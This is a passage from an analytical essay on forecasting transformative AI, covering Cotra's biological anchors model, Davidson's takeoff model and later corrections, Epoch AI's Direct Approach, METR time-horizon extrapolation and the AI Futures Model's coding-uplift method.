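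She set the weights by starting with the largest compute estimates. She thought it 90% likely that the evolution anchor's compute or less would be enough, and 80% likely that the long-horizon anchor's compute or less would be. She then divided the 80% according to how plausible each anchor seemed. She could see how someone might put the second figure at a third instead of 80%, so the weights are opinions that could reasonably vary a lot.

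Cotra also ruled out the lowest compute requirements. Training AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that much computation were enough for transformative AI, she reasoned, some company would already have built it. So she set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to about zero and reduced the probabilities between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

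Adding the weights from the top of the table gives a cumulative 35% by the genome anchor and 65% by the medium-horizon anchor. The median of the combined distribution is therefore close to the medium-horizon anchor, around 10^34 or 10^35 FLOP.

### When could somebody afford it?

The second half of the model projects three trends. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, depending on the anchor, again up to a limit.

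Very few of these inputs are purely data:

| Input | Cotra's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Brain's processing rate | 10^15 FLOP per second | Review of the neuroscience, with wide uncertainty |
| Allowance for worse design | Tenfold | Judgment |
| Number of parameters | 3 × 10^14 | Ratio in existing networks, extrapolated |
| Growth in trials | Power of about 0.8 | Theory and experiments, extrapolated |
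| Horizon length | 1 second to 32 years | Judgment |
| Weights on the anchors | 5% to 30% | Judgment |
| Price of computation | Halves every 2.5 years | Past trend, with a judged limit |
| Spending | Doubles every 2 years after 2025 | Judgment, with past megaprojects as a guide to the ceiling |
| Algorithms | Requirement halves every 2 to 3 years | Mainly one study, adjusted by judgment |

For each year, the model gives the probability that the affordable computation exceeds the requirement. That probability was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The 2100 figure can't go above 90%, because Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if even the evolution anchor was too low.

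She thought the curve was too high for the next few years, when obstacles such as regulation might delay transformative AI, and too low for the distant future, when researchers would probably have found other ways to build it.

### The arithmetic of closing a gap

A much simpler calculation reproduces most of the model's behaviour. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took roughly 10^23 FLOP to train. If transformative AI needs 10^35, the gap is 12 orders of magnitude, and the time to close it is

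years = orders of magnitude ÷ log10(yearly growth in effective compute)

If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it gains log10(3.6) = 0.556 orders of magnitude annually and closes the gap in about 22 years, in 2042. If it grows 10.7-fold, it gains 1.029 orders of magnitude annually and closes the gap in about 12 years, in 2032. Tripling the growth rate therefore brings the date forward by ten years, while tripling the starting computation brings it forward by only about ten months at the slower rate.

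Cotra's model mainly adds to this division growth rates that change over time. Her annual rates after 2025 were 1.32-fold for price, 1.41-fold for spending and about 1.32-fold for algorithms, which multiply to roughly 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, 12 orders of magnitude take 30 years.

The ceiling on spending can add almost another decade. Suppose the largest run costs $1 billion at the start and the ceiling is about $250 billion. Spending reaches the ceiling after eight doublings, or 16 years, when developers have crossed 6.4 of the 12 orders of magnitude. After that, progress comes only from cheaper hardware and better algorithms, which together give about a 1.8-fold gain each year. The remaining 5.6 orders of magnitude take nearly 23 more years, for a total of 39.

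Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy added an effect that shortens the forecast timeline. Once AI can do part of AI research, it speeds up the research that produces the next AI. Davidson simulated this with an economic model in which investment rises as AI gradually takes over more tasks. His central estimate was that AI able to do every task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value. With his best-guess settings, the model reached full automation of the economy around 2040.

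Davidson's model also limited AI training to at most 10% of the world's computing hardware. Under the original settings, training hit that limit in about 2029, and the growth of physical training computation then dropped from about 90% a year to about 25%.

### Comparing the growth rates with events

Cotra revised her forecast before anyone had measured the trends properly. In August 2022 she moved her median from 2050 to 2040. The fuller check came from Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, who replaced the inputs to Davidson's model with measurements by Epoch AI:

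| Growth per year | Davidson's settings | Epoch AI's measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training computation | 1.9-fold | 4- to 5-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 1.3-fold | about 3-fold |
| Effective compute | about 2.5-fold | about 12-fold |

Physical computation grew because companies spent about 2.5 times as much on training each year as the year before, and because hardware became 35–60% more cost-effective annually. Cotra had assumed hardware would improve by about 32% a year, slightly below that range.

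Alexander made a similar comparison for both models in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). By his figures, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were nearly right about spending and hardware prices, but they did not account for training runs getting longer, and they assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, which was far too low.

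The two accounts disagree about how much of the error came from algorithms. Because growth compounds, it is fairest to divide the error on a logarithmic scale. By Alexander's figures, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall in Cotra's forecast. By Crox's figures, they account for about half of the shortfall in Davidson's, because Davidson's settings also badly underestimated the growth in physical computation.

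It was also the input Cotra had studied least, as she said in the report. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown on image recognition. They found that by 2019 a program could match AlexNet, a system from 2012, with 44 times less training computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, with a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can improve quickly on a narrow test with a clear score, but nobody could yet test directly whether a change helped with transformative AI.

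Her adjustment explains less than a third of the error. Halving the compute needed every 16 months is an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year, still far below threefold. The larger problem was the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and according to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and hard ones.

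Estimates of faster progress were available by the time of Davidson's model. His summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, cites a newer Epoch AI estimate that efficiency in image recognition doubled every ten months, or grew 2.3-fold a year, and adds that progress on language models was probably faster.

The threefold figure is also uncertain. Some critics think it confuses making existing systems cheaper with making new ones better, and Crox's pessimistic scenario uses only 1.5-fold. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* combines several methods and estimates about fourfold, with substantial uncertainty.

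### What correcting the inputs does

Crox changed two things in Davidson's model, and reported the effect of each:

| Version of the model | Full economic automation |
|---|---|
| Original | about 2040 |
| Measured growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |
| Both, with growth slowing as costs rise (Crox's central scenario) | 2027–28 |
| Average of the central, optimistic and pessimistic scenarios | about 2030 |

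Crox's results show that Epoch AI's measurements account for only about half of the shift to 2030, although Alexander attributes the date to them alone. The other half comes from cutting the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, a much less secure correction. Crox judged that the best AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and estimated their effective compute at about 10^27 FLOP. Crox then calculated how much more compute full automation would require, using Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute.

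Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data. The pessimistic scenario starts from 1% and widens the distance to eight orders of magnitude. This raises the requirement to 10^35 and, with slower growth, delays full automation until about 2036. The optimistic scenario starts from 10% and has AI automating every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened.

Alexander thinks that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast of Cotra's own model very close to today's views. The simple division seems at first to support this. His figures imply that Cotra expected physical computation to grow about 2.8-fold a year. Threefold yearly progress in algorithms raises that to 8.4-fold, and at that rate 12 orders of magnitude take 13 years.

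However, Cotra also capped algorithmic improvement at a thousandfold for the medium-horizon anchor. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they would reach that cap in just over six years. Growth in physical computation alone would have to supply the other nine orders of magnitude, which would take about 20 years, hardly less than with the original rate of algorithmic progress. Anyone who corrects that rate therefore has to reconsider the cap too.

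### Why the sensitivity analysis missed it

A sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs to see how much the output changes. Cotra published cautious and aggressive versions of her forecast, along with a spreadsheet that let readers try their own numbers. Even so, her forecast gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by the date that is now a typical median forecast.

The blogger nostalgebraist had seen part of the problem. He argued that the elaborate model depended largely on one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper at the historical pace (Moore's law). If it does, somebody will eventually be able to afford almost any amount of computing the model says is required. He added in passing that the forecast for algorithms came mostly from one paper and deserved little trust. Alexander thinks he was wrong about Moore's law but right that one or two roughly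 guessed inputs could determine the result.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra spent most of her time on the training requirement, for which she gave a distribution spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude. She used single values for the growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that these single values made the model overconfident, and that the halving times should have been distributions that change over time. He also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, though he had two more years of data than she did.

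The effect is easy to see in a table of how many years it takes to close different gaps:

| Gap (orders of magnitude) | 2.5-fold growth | 3.6-fold growth | 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 23 | 16 | 9 |
| 12 | 30 | 22 | 12 |
| 15 | 38 | 27 | 15 |

Fixing growth at 3.6-fold and varying only the gap gives a range of 16 to 27 years. Despite its width, this range excludes the 12 years that result from the middle gap and the measured growth rate.

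Varying the growth rate would have helped only if the range was wide enough. Suppose physical computation grows 2.8-fold a year and the gap is 12 orders of magnitude. Moving the halving time for algorithms across Cotra's range, from two years to three, changes the time needed to close the gap from about 20 years to 22. An analyst would conclude that this input hardly matters. The actual halving time was about seven and a half months. The fastest figure in the studies Cotra consulted was 13 months, so even a range covering all her evidence would have excluded the actual rate. Hobbhahn's remedy works only if the forecaster allows for the evidence coming from the wrong kind of task as well as for differences between the studies.

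Other people's estimates don't reliably fill the gap either. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that putting superforecasters' figures from a 2022 tournament into Cotra's model moved the median to about 2090. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* found that the growth of spending made more difference than any other input tested in that comparison, but which input looks most important depends on whose estimates are substituted.

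### Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method. He saw no reason to estimate how much computation an artificial system needs from the amount used by brains or evolution. He also expected new ideas in AI to make the calculation irrelevant. A steady rate of algorithmic progress couldn't represent such ideas, just as spending more on the methods of 1900 couldn't have produced a working aeroplane.

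Alexander's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors* relays one of Yudkowsky's tests. If algorithms halve the required computation three or four times in a decade, a programmer with only the knowledge of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, by using 8 to 16 times as much computation. Yudkowsky thought this absurd, because researchers in 2006 were only beginning to learn how to train deep networks. This is a good objection to assuming that extra computation can make up for old algorithms. A phrase like "the computation required with 2020 algorithms" becomes less meaningful as the base year gets earlier.

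So far, though, AI has advanced without the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. Alexander counts two changes of pace in recent AI history: training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and from about 2024 AI could handle much longer tasks when developers let it compute for longer before answering. He considers neither large enough to count as a new paradigm. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would come sooner than Cotra predicted however it happened, because if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Existing methods instead produced results sooner, and his conclusion about the date has held up better than hers.

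Alexander thinks the dispute over the anchors mattered little, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel and keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the forecast. Crox's results suggest otherwise. Cutting the requirement in Davidson's model moved the date by eight years, more than correcting the growth rates did. The cancelling makes the average insensitive to the extreme anchors, but the middle anchor could still be wrong. Crox's lower figure came from observing AI systems at work, and relied on biology only through Davidson's distance between levels of automation. If that figure is roughly correct, Yudkowsky was right to distrust the anchors.

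### Karnofsky's reply: bounds instead of a date

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, agreed with many of the criticisms. The model treats transformative AI as the product of one enormous training run, and he thought it would almost certainly come about differently. But he argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method could still rule out extreme views. It implied that by 2060 developers could afford almost any training run that anyone had reason to think necessary. Anyone who gave transformative AI little chance by then would have to explain what else would delay it.

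He turned this into ranges that he could imagine somebody defending:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he found defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

The lower limits look sound today, but the upper limit for 2036 looks too low. Metaculus users now put the median for their version of AGI in April 2030, so they give it more than a 50% chance by 2036, which Karnofsky would have found hard to understand. Their question isn't about transformative AI, but their forecast would fit his range only if transformative AI came long after their version of AGI.

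The method was always better suited to estimating the latest likely arrival date of transformative AI than the earliest. If an expensive brute-force approach will work, AI is likely to arrive by the year developers can afford it. A cheaper approach could work sooner, but the method doesn't estimate how much sooner. Epoch AI therefore described the date for training one big model as a "soft upper bound" on the arrival of transformative AI.

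In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's report for general readers, Karnofsky wrote that the model seemed more likely to be too conservative than too aggressive. He still kept his own estimates close to it because he felt that dramatic claims carry a burden of proof. For the same reason, he gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060, although his "mild surprise" at the idea of it not arriving by then would normally have meant 60–65%. Cotra had already assumed slower algorithmic progress out of caution, so Karnofsky's adjustment made a forecast that was already too conservative even more so.

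### Checks to run on a compute-based model

Most of these problems were possible to find with a calculator and the published inputs. Someone about to rely on a compute-based forecast can do the following:

1. Reduce the model to one division, the gap in orders of magnitude over the logarithm of yearly growth. If the result is more than a few years from the model's date, find the ceiling, delay or feedback that makes the difference.
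2. Write beside each input how long the modeller spent on it and what the figure was measured on. A growth rate taken from a different task needs a much wider range than the original study reports.
3. Rerun the model with the most extreme values that an informed critic would defend, first one input at a time and then several together. Use a distribution for the growth rates as well as for the requirement, as Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* does for algorithms.
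4. Work out when each ceiling takes effect, and do it again after changing any growth rate.
5. List the adjustments made out of caution. If they all delay the date, remove them together and see how far it moves.
6. Estimate the requirement a second way, from what current systems can do. Davidson's 10^36 and Crox's 2 × 10^32 are 3.7 orders of magnitude apart, which is worth almost seven years at 3.6-fold growth and under four at 10.7-fold.
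7. Check that "affordable" covers more than the final training run. A comment on Crox's post cites estimates that OpenAI spent $400 million training GPT-4.5, against $7 billion on all its computing in 2024.
8. Compare the assumed growth with measurements every year. After two years, 3.6-fold growth multiplies effective compute by 13 and 10.7-fold growth multiplies it by 114, a difference large enough to notice even with poor measurements.

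## Extrapolating scaling laws and measured capabilities

A forecaster who distrusts comparisons with the brain can start from measurements of AI systems instead. Developers record how well a system predicts text, METR measures the length of the tasks it can complete, and companies ask their engineers how much faster they work with it. These measurements have improved steadily enough to extrapolate. The forecaster still has to choose the value at which AI becomes transformative, or becomes an Automated Coder, which takes as much judgment as choosing Cotra's anchors did.

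### From prediction error to a compute requirement

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text. Developers measure its success by the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If it gave the right token a probability of one in ten, the loss on that token is 2.3. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale.

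Loss falls predictably as models and their training data grow, and a formula for this is called a scaling law. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, uses one that DeepMind researchers fitted to more than 400 language models:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. DeepMind's estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which training cannot remove. The other two terms make up the excess loss.

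Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, connected the excess loss to how long an AI could pass for a human. Imagine a judge who reads a scientific text and has to decide whether a scientist or an AI wrote it. Each token provides a little evidence, and for an ideal judge the average amount is the excess loss. Someone who starts at even odds is 90% sure when the odds reach 9 to 1, which takes ln 9, or about 2.2, units of evidence:

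tokens an ideal judge needs ≈ 2.2 ÷ excess loss

DeepMind's Chinchilla model had an excess loss of about 0.25 by this formula, so an ideal judge would have identified its text as machine-written within nine tokens. Epoch AI's median guess is that human judges need 53 times as much text. Under this method, an AI counts as being as competent as a scientist if a human judge is still unsure which of them wrote the text after reading the length of a scientific paper or more. Epoch AI chose science because automating it seemed the most likely way for software alone to transform the economy.

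The default range for the length of text is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint of about 21,000 on a logarithmic scale. Dividing by 53 leaves about 400 tokens for an ideal judge, so the excess loss has to fall to 2.2 ÷ 400, or 0.0055. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and with the cheapest split between parameters and data, the formula reduces to

excess loss ≈ 814 × (training FLOP ÷ 6)^−0.1535

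An excess loss of 0.0055 then requires roughly 3 × 10^34 FLOP, close to Cotra's median even though the calculation uses nothing from biology.

The small exponent makes the result very sensitive to its assumptions. Requiring the AI to pass for ten times as long multiplies the computation by about three million. In Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, a 2024 explanation of the method, that change moved the median arrival date from 2033 to 2057. Assuming that human judges are only two to five times slower than an ideal judge moved it to 2076.

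The scaling law is also uncertain. In April 2024, Epoch AI's researchers reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published graph and found that the formula did not fit the data. Their own fit would lower the requirement in the example above from 3 × 10^34 to about 4 × 10^31 FLOP. When Convergence Analysis put the new fit into a version of Epoch AI's code with somewhat different assumptions, the median moved from 2054 to 2044.

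### An upper bound with a date attached

An AI that could imitate scientists perfectly could presumably do science, but it might be able to do science long before its imitation was perfect. AI might also transform the economy in some other way. Epoch AI therefore calls the compute requirement a soft upper bound. It is soft because the scaling law may not hold at that scale and the inputs are guesses.

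A forecast needs a central estimate, however, so Epoch AI moved the whole distribution towards 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time. It multiplied the distance from 10^25, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, which turns 3 × 10^34 into about 6 × 10^31. No data support that fraction. *A compute based framework for thinking about the future* gives a similar personal estimate, centred on 10^32 FLOP with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

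Epoch AI then estimates when transformative AI will arrive much as Cotra did, by projecting spending, hardware and algorithms. The published defaults give a 57% chance by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI polled its own staff for five of the inputs, including the slowdown of human judges, which it considers perhaps the most subjective.

The model's defaults gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2025. It didn't, so forecasts that use these defaults now need to exclude that 10%. This lowers the chance of arrival by 2030 from 57% to (57 − 10) ÷ 90, or about 52%, and moves the median to about 2030.

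### What the loss leaves out

The Direct Approach assumes that a model's ability follows from its loss. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, provided new evidence on this by publishing the company's loss figures, and proposed that AI companies set common limits based partly on loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and is steered towards what works.

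Loss can miss large differences in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. Anthropic's measure may be comparable to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. The best systems were gaining about 15 ECI points a year in August. If the two measures are comparable, loss missed about a year and a half of progress between GPT-4o and o3.

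Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Anyone tracking only the loss would have concluded that progress had stopped. The loss has since fallen quickly again, though OpenAI used little test data and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact.

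All of this is consistent with the upper bound. If reinforcement learning produces abilities that pretraining hasn't, AI should become transformative at a higher loss and with less computation than the Direct Approach requires. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think further training may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a Superhuman AI Researcher. In that case, a forecast based on loss could be many years too late.

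Actual training runs are also smaller than many people assumed. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train. A forecaster who infers effective compute from companies' budgets could therefore start with an inaccurate estimate.

### Measuring the length of tasks

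METR measures ability directly by giving AI systems tasks in software engineering, machine learning and research. It rates each task's difficulty by how long the task takes a skilled person. The suite in use in early 2026 had about 230 tasks in 80 families, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR then fits a curve that shows how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

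The curve has this form:

odds of success = (50% horizon ÷ task length)^slope

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. If success follows a logistic curve in log task length, the 4-to-1 odds at the 80% horizon give a slope of ln 4 ÷ ln(137 ÷ 25), or about 0.81. GPT-5 should then succeed on about 94% of five-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour ones. A two-hour 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a system can reliably do any job that takes up to two hours.

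Between 2019 and 2024, the best 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. Using its revised suite of January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months since 2023. In the newest published estimate, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports a doubling every 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, and a horizon of about one working week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

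Individual time-horizon estimates have become very imprecise, because few test tasks are still too hard for the best systems. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 13 months of progress at the current pace. METR has since added much longer tasks, but in its November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still found that measurement is becoming more difficult.

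The type of task matters even more than the statistics. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's figure, the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check, but two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much bigger gap at 80% reliability. Horizons extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times longer than Google's.

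Naam compared companies' figures with estimates derived from the ECI, so some of the difference may come from the conversion. A constant 33-fold gap would delay every milestone by about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. Naam argues that the gap is growing. That would be a worse problem for the method, because the doubling time itself would be wrong for real work.

One would expect the gap to appear in work that nobody can check automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations in its November tests, and that METR's staff judged none of them useful. An Automated Coder would have to handle all coding work, including the parts with no automatic test.

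### How long a horizon, and how fast?

The date a time-horizon forecast gives depends partly on how long a task AI must be able to complete before it counts as an Automated Coder. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of this task length from three years to one, at 80% reliability, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The AI Futures Project admits that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough.

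The other question is whether each doubling of the time horizon takes as long as the one before, as in an ordinary exponential trend, or less time, as in a superexponential (faster-than-exponential) one. One argument for a superexponential trend is that someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, while going from one hour to two may require learning to plan. Another is that an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a trend with a constant doubling time never reaches.

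The table shows how the answers interact. It uses a starting 50% horizon of 40 hours and an assumed 80% horizon of 8 hours, because GPT-5's 80% horizon was a little under a fifth of its 50% horizon. The first doubling takes 3.6 months.

| 80% horizon required | Doublings | Months, constant doubling time | Months, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 4.4 | 16 | 13 |
| One year | 8.0 | 29 | 20 |
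| Three years | 9.6 | 34 | 23 |
| Ten years | 11.3 | 41 | 25 |
| No finite horizon is enough | infinite | never | 36 |

The bottom right figure, 36 months, is the sum of the infinite series 3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 + .... An AI on this curve reaches an infinite horizon in three years.

That property was central to a dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 in which AI overtakes human researchers in 2027. Its supporting timelines model gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. The blogger titotal objected that year that there was little evidence for such a curve and that its shape largely determined the result. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months, even for a system that can currently manage only one second of work, so measurements of current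 systems would hardly affect the predicted date.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted some of the criticisms and promised several changes to the write-up, but still disagreed about method. The model's successor, released in December 2025, kept the parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling gets, which could move its predicted date by two decades. In August 2026, the authors said that disagreement about the trend's shape was one reason they were looking beyond time horizons. They thereby largely conceded titotal's main point, though this doesn't show that the faster curve is wrong.

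The data haven't settled the question either. *AI 2027*'s faster-than-exponential line put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, as a commenter on tdo's post noted that August, when GPT-5 reached 25 minutes. The best system METR had measured by the end of the year had a *50%* horizon of about five hours, so its 80% horizon was almost certainly far below four hours. But growth has clearly sped up since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40% acceleration in METR's trend to October 2024, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning.

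With only two years of data, a one-time increase in the growth rate looks much like continuous acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post on the tenfold yearly growth, predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than the rest. The trend had not slowed by November 2026.

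### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model uses such measurements in a larger simulation. It projects computing power and research labour to obtain effective compute, then converts that into an ability score on the ECI. Another module uses this score to estimate how much coding AI systems can do and adds it to the work of human engineers. As in Davidson's model, AI's help with research raises effective compute further. Since August 2026, the model has also included the time needed to train a new system before better algorithms take effect, which makes very rapid progress less likely.

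Forecasters still have to estimate the effective compute at which the Automated Coder arrives. The original model used only time horizons for this. The August version added methods based on coding uplift and revenue, and each of the three authors chose how to weight the results. They gave uplift the most weight because they have a clearer idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than of its time horizon or the revenue it would bring in.

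Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the AI Futures Project extrapolates uplift minus 1:

months = doubling time × log2[(uplift required − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20. Uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in about May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives the following:

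| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 required | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The last row shows the method's main advantage, which is that people who disagree a good deal about the uplift at the Automated Coder can still get similar dates. Using the full model's own median of 32 instead of 20 delays the date by less than four months.

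The present uplift matters more, and nobody knows it well. A METR experiment found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in an April 2026 survey. Depending on which figure is used, the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder ranges from September 2027 to the spring of 2030.

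The doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. That estimate was lengthened to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the system behind the second figure, was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues. If staff always exaggerate the extra speed by the same proportion, the doubling time is unaffected. But the two surveys differ, since the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

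The full model's doubling time gets shorter as AI approaches the Automated Coder, because AI speeds up its own development and the last tasks are automated more quickly. This shortening matters less for uplift than for time horizons, since uplift only has to double four or five times.

The revenue method assumes that the leading AI developer's yearly revenue rises exponentially with ability. So far it has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, or about tenfold a year. The method uses five- to sevenfold annual growth to allow for an expected slowdown. If the Automated Coder would arrive when revenue reaches 20 times its present level, sixfold annual growth would take log(20) ÷ log(6) = 1.67 years, or 20 months, to get there, and threefold growth would take about 33 months. The multiple of 20 is an illustration, and any real figure would also be a guess. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also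 depends on prices, on how much computing power a company devotes to customers and on how quickly customers adopt its products.

### Three methods, one answer

All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors took as a mildly encouraging sign. This agreement deserves less weight than agreement between three independent forecasts would, because the same people chose the inputs for each method, and all three use the same projection of effective compute to convert requirements into dates. The authors say they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs but may have been biased without knowing it, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift calculation before he set his own uplift inputs. With the settings of Brendan Halstead, the third author, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035.

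In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic, which contradicted the model. They derived it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a twofold acceleration is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

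A 1.7-fold speed-up in progress is a much larger effect than a 1.7-fold coding uplift, because research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster coding doesn't supply. If the estimate is right, the model was wrong about the present as well as the future. The authors looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

The estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli argues that growth in computing power for experiments likely contributed to the acceleration. If so, AI would have caused less of it, and the August model would be less wrong. Even Lifland and colleagues' date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher depends on which evidence they used. When they also required the simulated futures to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later.

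A forecaster using any of these methods can decide in advance what would count against it:

| Method | Range of the extrapolation | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach | From 10^25 FLOP, the largest run of 2023, to about 3 × 10^34 | Ability keeps rising while loss stays flat, or loss stops following the scaling law in larger runs |
| Time horizon | From a week of work at 50% reliability to a year or more at 80% | Horizons on companies' own work grow more slowly than horizons on test tasks |
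| Coding uplift | From 2-fold to between 20- and 32-fold | Controlled experiments find an uplift well below 3 in January 2027 or 5 in June 2027, the values Kokotajlo's inputs imply |
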